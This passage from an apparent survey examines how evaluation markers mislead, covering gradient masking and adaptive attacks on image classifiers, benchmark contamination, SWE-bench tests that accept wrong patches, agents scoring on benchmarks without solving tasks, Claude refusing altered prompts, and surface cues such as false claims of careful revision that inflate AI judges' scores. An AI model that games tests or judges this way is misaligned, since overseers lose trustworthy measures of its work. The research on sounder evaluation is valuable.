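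Some recent work relies only on the better-established claim that robust networks have meaningful gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) guides an image generator with an adversarially trained classifier, partly because developers can freely reshape an ordinary classifier's gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find meaningful changes to an image that would alter a prediction. Meaningful gradients may also weaken privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally have more recognisable gradients, and that robustness predicts how much of the private data behind a model an attacker can reconstruct.

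### Shape bias

Research on shape bias shows how an experiment can lead researchers to credit the wrong cause. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22% for a standard ResNet-50.

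They then repainted the ImageNet photos in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what a photo showed. Training on these images raised the network's shape bias to 81%. The network also became more robust to almost every distortion they tried, except blurring. They attributed the added robustness to the network's reliance on shape, but repainting had also exposed it to a much wider variety of textures and colours.

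To separate the effect of learning shape from that of seeing varied styles, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained some networks on edge drawings, which keep an object's outline but remove its texture. All the networks in the table below also trained on ordinary photos and classified about 87% of undamaged ones correctly. The middle column shows how often each network followed the shape in 100 images whose shape and texture conflicted, and the last shows average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

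| Additional training images | Shape answers | Accuracy on corrupted photos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.69% |
| Repainted photos | 34 | 77.64% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 62.01% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 71.81% |
| Edge drawings, then repainted photos | 62 | 71.55% |
| Repainted edge drawings blended with photos | 22 | 78.96% |

In the first two rows, shape bias and robustness rise together, as in the original finding. But across all six networks, the correlation between them is about −0.04. The four networks trained with repainting averaged 75.0% on corrupted photos, compared with 63.4% for the two trained without it. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles caused the robustness and that shape bias was a by-product.

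*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing 48 existing ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Shape bias did not predict performance across the full range of tests, and networks with more of it were less accurate on ordinary photos. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks best when shape and texture influenced them about equally. Networks that could use very fine detail, which people can hardly see, tended to do better on everything except attacks, so resembling human vision is not a general sign of robustness.

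*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes in image style but less robust to noise.

The two markers probably fared differently because one relates more directly to the change being tested. A gradient describes how a network responds to small changes in its input, and small attacks exploit that response. Shape bias describes how a network resolves an unusual conflict between two cues, which has no direct connection to noise or blur.

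### Breaking the network to test an explanation

Researchers can also reverse this kind of experiment by destroying what a marker is supposed to reflect and checking whether the marker remains. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. A map that highlights a bird's outline looks like evidence that the network recognised the bird.

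One check replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trained a network on shuffled labels, so it memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both cases. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values along the way, produced nearly the same maps after the weights were randomised.

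The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. A map that looks equally good for a trained network and a random one provides no evidence about what the network learned. Judging by eye was also unreliable for some other methods. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, even though the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

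Plain gradients passed both checks, so their appearance depends on the network. A marker needs this dependence, but it doesn't show that gradients indicate robustness. The same applies to newer explanation methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed considerably when the model's weights were randomized. This means the maps don't merely detect edges in the image, but it doesn't show whether they are correct.

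Another common test checks whether an explanation stays the same when the image changes slightly. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that a weakness in the network can make an accurate explanation fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, noise that barely changed an image's appearance made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies. An accurate explanation should change when the network's decision does, so the paper compares explanations only between similar images that receive the same label and nearly the same score.

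## Retesting good results with harder tests

Researchers who doubt a good result can give the same system a harder test. If a model scores 80% on the original test and 60% on a stricter version, it has kept three quarters of its original score. Unlike a training experiment, a retest doesn't require control over how the model learns, so outsiders can run one on a finished product.

A lower score on a retest doesn't always mean that the first score was misleading. The new test may be harder in ways unrelated to the target property. If someone picked the system for its high score, we should also expect a small drop on any fresh test, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Retests are most convincing when researchers check the new test too, for example by showing that people find both versions equally difficult.

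### Why an attack can fail on a fragile network

Many early retests concerned image classifiers. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right under attack, and most attacks search for a harmful change by following the gradient of the network's loss. In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes a small step that raises the loss, returns to the nearest allowed image if the step went past the limit, and repeats:

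$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

Here α sets the size of the step and Π stands for the return to the allowed range.

If the search finds an allowed image that the network gets wrong, the network is not robust for that photo. If it finds nothing, either no such image exists or the search was too weak. In gradient masking, the network remains fragile but has no useful gradient to guide the attack, so its robust accuracy looks high because the attack misses images that the network gets wrong.

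*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a simple way an attack can fail on a fragile network. Suppose a classifier with two classes scores the correct one s points higher than the other. The gradient of the usual loss is then proportional to 1/(1 + eˢ), which is about 0.12 for a lead of 2. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises the lead to 200 and reduces this factor to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow. But the multiplication doesn't change which score is highest, so the network classifies every possible image as before and is exactly as fragile. Croce and Hein found that nearly all the gradients of one published classifier were zero for this reason, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work.

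### Published defences under stronger attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, excluding those with proofs. Seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed to get around it defeated six of them completely and one partly, within the original papers' limits on image changes. Five of the seven were left with accuracies of 5% or less. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training instead. The better known of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

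They also gave evaluators five warning signs of masking:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the network's internals do better than attacks with full access.
- Attacks with no limit on how far they can change the image still sometimes fail.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

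Each sign is a result that should be impossible if the attack is working properly. For instance, an attacker with full access could ignore the extra information, so an attack that does worse with it is using it badly. An attacker with no limit on how much to change an image could replace a photo of a dog with a photo of a cat, so an attack without that limit should always succeed.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these five signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that evaluators nevertheless began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. They object that a defence can rely on masking without showing the five signs, so passing the checklist can itself be misleading.

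Almost no defence papers in 2017 reported adaptive attacks, which target the specific defence under test, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then retested 13 recent defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They got around every one, usually reducing its accuracy to that of an undefended or otherwise standard model. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they didn't choose them based on the results, and they reported every defence they initially selected.

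Most of the 13 papers already included adaptive attacks. Some reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a quantity that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image the network classified correctly. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Surviving an attack is therefore a weak marker of robustness unless the reader knows how good the attack was, and developers have little incentive to find attacks that break their own defences.

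Croce and Hein tried to take that choice away from developers with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, three of which use gradients. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 classifiers, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) shows that stronger attacks can be found for some defences. It describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence, and for 10 of 24 defences the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did.

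AutoAttack remains in use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark. The results for networks with aligned gradients also came from AutoAttack. Training that reshapes gradients could plausibly mask them, so it is reassuring that one of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients. An attack designed for those networks might still lower their scores.

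### Smooth attack curves

Evaluators sometimes look at how an attack unfolds as well as how it ends. If the loss rises slowly and smoothly from step to step, the network may seem robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this idea on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two had been trained against attacks, one with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and the other with up to 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

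The two networks had smooth loss curves that ended at similar heights, 0.388 and 0.440. But when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.2, the first network kept only 8.35% accuracy and the second kept 68.24%. At the start of the attack, the gradient's direction was also much steadier in the first network, which was weaker against large changes. Durgule concludes that smooth curves describe the attacker's search and don't measure robustness.

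The comparison of loss curves is weaker evidence against using them as a marker than it appears. Durgule recorded the curves with changes of up to 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so a good marker should have looked similar for both. The experiment does show that a smooth curve under a small attack does not predict robustness to one twice as large, at least for one small design and one simple dataset.

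### Certified robustness

A proof that no allowed change to an input can alter a classifier's answer would rule out every attack that uses only those changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to get such a proof for a classifier of any size. In their version of randomised smoothing, an ordinary network labels many copies of the input, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

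Suppose the network labels a share p_A of the noisy copies "dog" and a share p_B with the next most common label. The smoothed classifier's answer is then certain to stay "dog" for every change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as before. With σ = 0.5, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of about 0.64, and shares of 99% and 1% give about 1.16.

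The proof works by finding the worst network that fits the observed shares. Changing the photo by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. With two classes, the share of "dog" labels falls fastest if the boundary between the classes is flat and lies at right angles to the move. Even then, the share is still

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No cleverer attack can do better, because the calculation already covers every possible network with those shares.

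On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius and got these results:

| L2 radius | Correct, with a certificate | Correct on ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. These changes are small, but protecting against them greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

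The certificate covers only changes of a limited L2 size, so it doesn't apply to a rotated photo or to thick fog, which alter many pixels by a large amount. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that certify regions of other shapes, along with negative results on the limits of smoothing. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct, which had to be checked separately for the table.

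The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so evaluators estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If all 1,000 noisy copies of an input get the same label and the evaluator accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 99.3%, and the radius cannot exceed about 2.5σ. More copies would allow a larger radius for the same network. A small certified radius is only weak evidence that a classifier is fragile, because it may reflect a small sample or a cautious proof.

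### New questions for language models

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. A simple check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model scores as well on them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They checked that the new set was no harder. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. When people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models that predated GSM8K,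 and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

On new problems of matched difficulty, the worst models scored about 8% lower, and some model families did worse at nearly every size. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6, so memorisation probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. Even the models with inflated scores kept most of their accuracy on the new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of them.

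*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the new versions, which is what contamination would produce. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did.

They also stress the variation in scores across the 50 sets. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Chance alone could produce a gap that wide. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best score on 50 such sets would be about 18 points above its worst on average. The variation still shows that the models solved some versions of a problem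 and failed others that required the same steps.

In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Fragile reasoning is a more likely cause of such a large drop than contamination, since a model that had memorised the answer could have repeated it and been right.

### Memorised answers and fragile reasoning

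Both problems lower the score on a rewritten test, but new questions solve the first, while the second requires a better model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing text almost exactly, which typically works only if the question has barely changed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes using two kinds of edit to distinguish memorisation from reasoning. A model that reasons should keep its answer when the question is paraphrased and change it when the question's meaning changes. A model that relies on memory may fail on the paraphrase, and may give the old answer to the altered question.

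Wrong answers can help explain why a model failed a modified problem, but a score that only counts errors omits this information. Suppose the answer to a published problem is 42, and changing one number makes it 54. A model that still answers 42 has probably memorized the original answer, while one that answers 51 has probably made a mistake in working out the new one.

*MemoReason* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about documents, replacing the real people and places in each document with invented ones. On reasoning questions where this changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse. Where the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse, and score changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. If unfamiliar names had confused the models, scores should have fallen on both groups of questions. The difference suggests that models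 were using remembered facts instead of the information in the document.

Some coding tests show a drop in accuracy without identifying its cause. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asks models to predict a program's output, then repeats the test with rewritten programs that follow the same logic but have different inputs and outputs. Qwen-2.5-14B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 50.8% to 42.0%, and every other model's accuracy also fell. The paper attributes the drops to memorisation, but some of the loss could occur because the models handle the new values less reliably. Separating these two explanations would require examining the errors.

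Researchers can also keep the questions unchanged and sort them by how familiar they are to each model. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and checked which questions each model could reconstruct. It reports that accuracy was higher on those questions than on the others, by 7.4 points when the models could see the answer options and by 14.5 points when they could not. This gap may overstate the effect of memorisation, because the questions a model can reconstruct may also cover better-known facts. Larger models outscored smaller ones mainly on less familiar questions, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain their advantage.

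More capable models have also become less sensitive to odd formatting. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Most of the leading models coped well, but models with public weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the changes, and up to 100% on some of them. Claude was an exception among the leading models because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers the score but doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

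### Wrong patches that pass

Coding benchmarks show how difficult it is to write a harder test that is also fair. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each is based on a real problem report and comes with the solution the project adopted and a set of tests. An agent sees the report and the code, but not the tests, and proposes a code change, called a patch. Passing the tests is the marker for the target property, which is fixing the problem.

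In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests, ran them on both the official solution and the agents' patches, and examined the disagreements by hand. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test only covered cases where both the x and y values had gaps. One agent's patch passed that test but produced an error when only x or only y had gaps.

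The new tests showed that the original tests for 26 tasks were inadequate, and that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed them were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found faults in the software that reads the test results, which brought the number of wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified to 169. Correcting the scores changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on its leaderboard. The very top changed little, with the agents in first and second place becoming joint first.

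In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, while the additional tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches. As with attacks on image classifiers, passing one harder test was little evidence that a result would survive a better one.

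The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% (394 tasks solved) to 62.20% (311 tasks), which moved it from first place to fifth. The old and new rankings of the 30 agents still correlated at 0.82, so the original score was a better guide to an agent's rough position than to how often its patches worked.

When Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were also wrong at first because they required details specific to the official solution, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them. If they had left those tasks out, they would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

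Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task was to change how a program passes a password to a database. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches that passed it would fail if the password were a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the system requires text. But their summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, so another reviewer might say that the new test goes beyond the task. Tests also can't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch.

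### Correct patches that fail

*SWE-ABS* retested only patches that had already passed, so its corrections could lower scores but never raise them. The leading agent had failed 106 tasks, and some of those failures may have been caused by flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined this other kind of error. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an earlier version. The 2026 audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks.

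In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests worked only if the patch contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task did not specify. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

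The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge and every other task was fair, the highest score an honest solver could expect would be 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure progress.

Contamination makes overly strict tests less reliable, because a model trained on the official solution can reproduce the details that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that was missing from the task but appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three could reproduce parts of some official solutions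 or task descriptions. A pass on such a task may be better evidence of exposure to the answer than of skill. The audit doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

Weak tests raise the scores of agents that often produce incomplete fixes, while strict tests lower the scores of agents that solve problems in unusual ways. These effects probably won't cancel out, so two agents with the same score could differ considerably in how many problems they actually fixed.

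### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. About a week later, *SWE-ABS* reported that stronger tests lowered agents' scores on 150 sampled SWE-Bench Pro tasks by an average of 16.46 points, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro was much harder for agents, but its tests were no better at catching wrong patches.

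OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while software engineers classed 249 as broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Again, some tests required details that the task didn't specify, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

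The best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the higher score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It could have done so with an incomplete fix, a lucky guess about an unstated requirement or knowledge of the official solution. Some of the rise may therefore have come from passing broken tasks, but there are too few of them to account for all 57 points.

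Other agent benchmarks have similar faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two requirements: a task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and a pass should mean that the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws under the first requirement and seven under the second. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (April 2026) reported that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed that an agent could score highly on well-known agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

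An agent can sometimes pass a test without ability, even if it doesn't try to cheat. One benchmark that Zhu and colleagues assessed simulates airline customer service and includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy check on any benchmark of this kind, because its score shows how many tasks require no ability.

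## How human and AI judges respond to surface features

Developers use human or AI judges to rate essays, advice and other answers that a simple program can't check, and they treat a high rating as a marker of quality. If extra length or a neat layout can raise the rating on its own, a fragile model can also get a high rating.

### Changing the surface and keeping the content

Comparing ratings of different models can't show whether judges favour length, because models that write longer answers may also write better ones. Researchers therefore use a paired design. They take one answer, make a second version that differs in a single surface feature, and ask the judge to compare the two. An unbiased judge should call a tie, so any consistent preference must come from the feature. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measures that preference as

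$$b = P(\text{prefers the version with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the version without it})$$

If a judge picks the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in 20, and calls the other 20 ties, b is 0.4. Other researchers have the judge score each version separately and compare the averages.

The order of the two versions can also affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 65% of pairs of similar answers. Soumik reports almost no order effect in five newer judges, but that test used identical answers, which the 2023 judges also called ties. Showing each pair in both orders is therefore still safer.

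It is hard to change an answer's length or polish without changing its content. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes instructions for a language model to lengthen an answer by about half using only redundant phrasing, restated examples and elaborations of earlier claims. The paper pads only the worse answer in each pair, to test whether the extra length can lead judges to prefer it despite its lower quality. To study polish, it rewrites both answers so that neither gains an advantage in style.

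### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues ran an early paired test of length. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 91.3% of cases. GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%, or two of the 23.

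Soumik ran a less extreme test in 2025. A language model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions not to add facts. In another 25 pairs, the longer answer was better because the shorter one was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The table also includes formatting results from 50 further pairs.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer version | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Bias towards the formatted version |
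|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of b can be as large as 0.14. The preference for length is therefore clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the small negative values for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no preference. The results for the cut answers show that the judges detect missing content, but they don't distinguish a preference for length from one for quality, because the complete version is both longer and better.

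All such tests are hard to interpret because added length may add useful content. It is hard to write 114 extra words that no reader could use, and restating an explanation can help a beginner even if it adds no new facts. Some of the bias in the table may therefore be a reasonable preference. Repeating a list avoids this problem, but few real answers do that, so a judge could pass the repetition test and still reward ordinary padding.

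People sometimes favour long answers too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used regression to compare how people and four AI judges chose between answers to scientific questions. In 12,249 comparisons by researchers, people's choices were not significantly related to length, but two of the AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, people were 21.4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in length, a larger increase than for any of the AI judges. These are correlations among existing answers, so length may partly reflect thoroughness in either dataset.

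### Headings, bullet points and bold type

For the formatting test, Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type, and showed each pair in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version, including Claude, which had shown no preference for length. A judge unaffected by one surface feature can therefore still be highly sensitive to another.

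Good layout can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it may be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the people at 53%.

This comparison rests on only sixty human verdicts, which give a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 70%. The two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. A judge at 97% clearly differs from these two readers, but a judge at 73% may not.

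The preference also varied with the topic. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version every time for mathematics answers, but Claude had no preference for creative writing. Lists and headings probably help more in a technical answer than in a story, as Soumik acknowledges. The human results aren't broken down by topic, so we can't use them to tell how much of the preference in technical answers was justified.

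### Citations, labels and claims of careful revision

Citations could be a reliable sign of quality, because a reader can check them. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges on pairs of answers, altering the reference list of one answer in each pair but not the answer itself. The judges had no access to the cited sources, so they could judge only how the citations looked. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Attaching the wrong web address to each title, which a reader following the links would notice immediately, had an effect of only 2 to 4 points.

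Incorrect past years also did more damage than future years, even though a source from the future is obviously fake. This may be because the judges treated old sources as worse. *The Silent Judge* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that AI judges consistently favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over answers labelled as written in 1950. Those judges also preferred answers credited to an expert, followed by a person, a language model and an unknown source.

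In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of cue on seven AI judges, using answers to 4,500 questions. One of the judges, Llama 3.1-8B, gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. Several of the cues changed its average score as follows:

| Added to the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A claim that someone had carefully revised it | +0.78 |
| A plausible academic citation | +0.02 |
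| A label crediting it to GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| A label crediting it to GPT-2, a much weaker model | −0.38 |
| A note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 |
| A note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |

Any model can add a claim of careful revision to any answer, so the claim does not distinguish strong models from weak ones. Yet it raised the score far more than a citation did. The other favourable cues had little effect, and praise from reviewers lowered the score. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score from each of the seven judges, including by 0.85 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. A fragile model may therefore gain more by avoiding signs of low quality than by adding signs of high quality.

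Some labels carry real information, so people would be wrong to ignore them all. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score representing how well it would generalise. People who saw only the accuracy score avoided the poor systems at high rates, which improved performance enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the pool. People who saw both scores still handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

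### When surface features hide a wrong answer

Surface features matter more when they make a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one than when they sway a choice between two equally good answers. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, tested whether this happens on questions with objectively correct answers. A large language model added a cue, such as an air of novelty, to the wrong answer in each pair while trying to keep the answer's conclusion the same. Across seven small open models used as judges, the average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points. For Llama 3.1-8B, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

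The average overstates the effect of a typical cue because Lai and colleagues kept only cues that raised the judge's error rate on these same questions. Larger Qwen2.5 models had fewer such weaknesses. The search found 48 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the one with 7 billion and 19 in the one with 14 billion. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger judge, was still highly susceptible to several of them.

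Researchers can also reverse the paired design by changing a response's substance and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge decided whether a response met a written criterion, then judged a version altered to reverse the correct verdict. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Ambiguous criteria or badly altered responses may explain some of the failures. Tests of surface bias can't detect this insensitivity to substance, because a judge that always keeps its verdict would pass them.

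### Correcting for length and style

The simplest correction is to tell the judge to ignore the feature. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction to ignore length, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict worked somewhat better in Soumik's experiments, reducing formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It didn't reduce length bias in any of the five judges, and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

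Soumik also combined step-by-step reasoning with a list of criteria and ran each comparison in both orders, calling a tie when the verdicts disagreed. Claude's agreement with human judgments on 400 comparisons rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. But its bias towards formatting rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, so better agreement with people doesn't prove that a correction has removed the bias it targeted.

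Calling a tie whenever the two orders disagree can also discard correct verdicts. Soumik tried this rule alone on 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other looked more appealing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

Another approach leaves the judge alone and corrects the results afterwards. Length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, use a regression to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. In simplified form, the log-odds that a judge prefers model A's answer to model B's are

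$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (s_A - s_B) + \varphi L$$

where s is the strength of each model, L is the difference in length and φ is how much the judge favours length. The analyst estimates s and φ from many verdicts, then sets L to zero to predict how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

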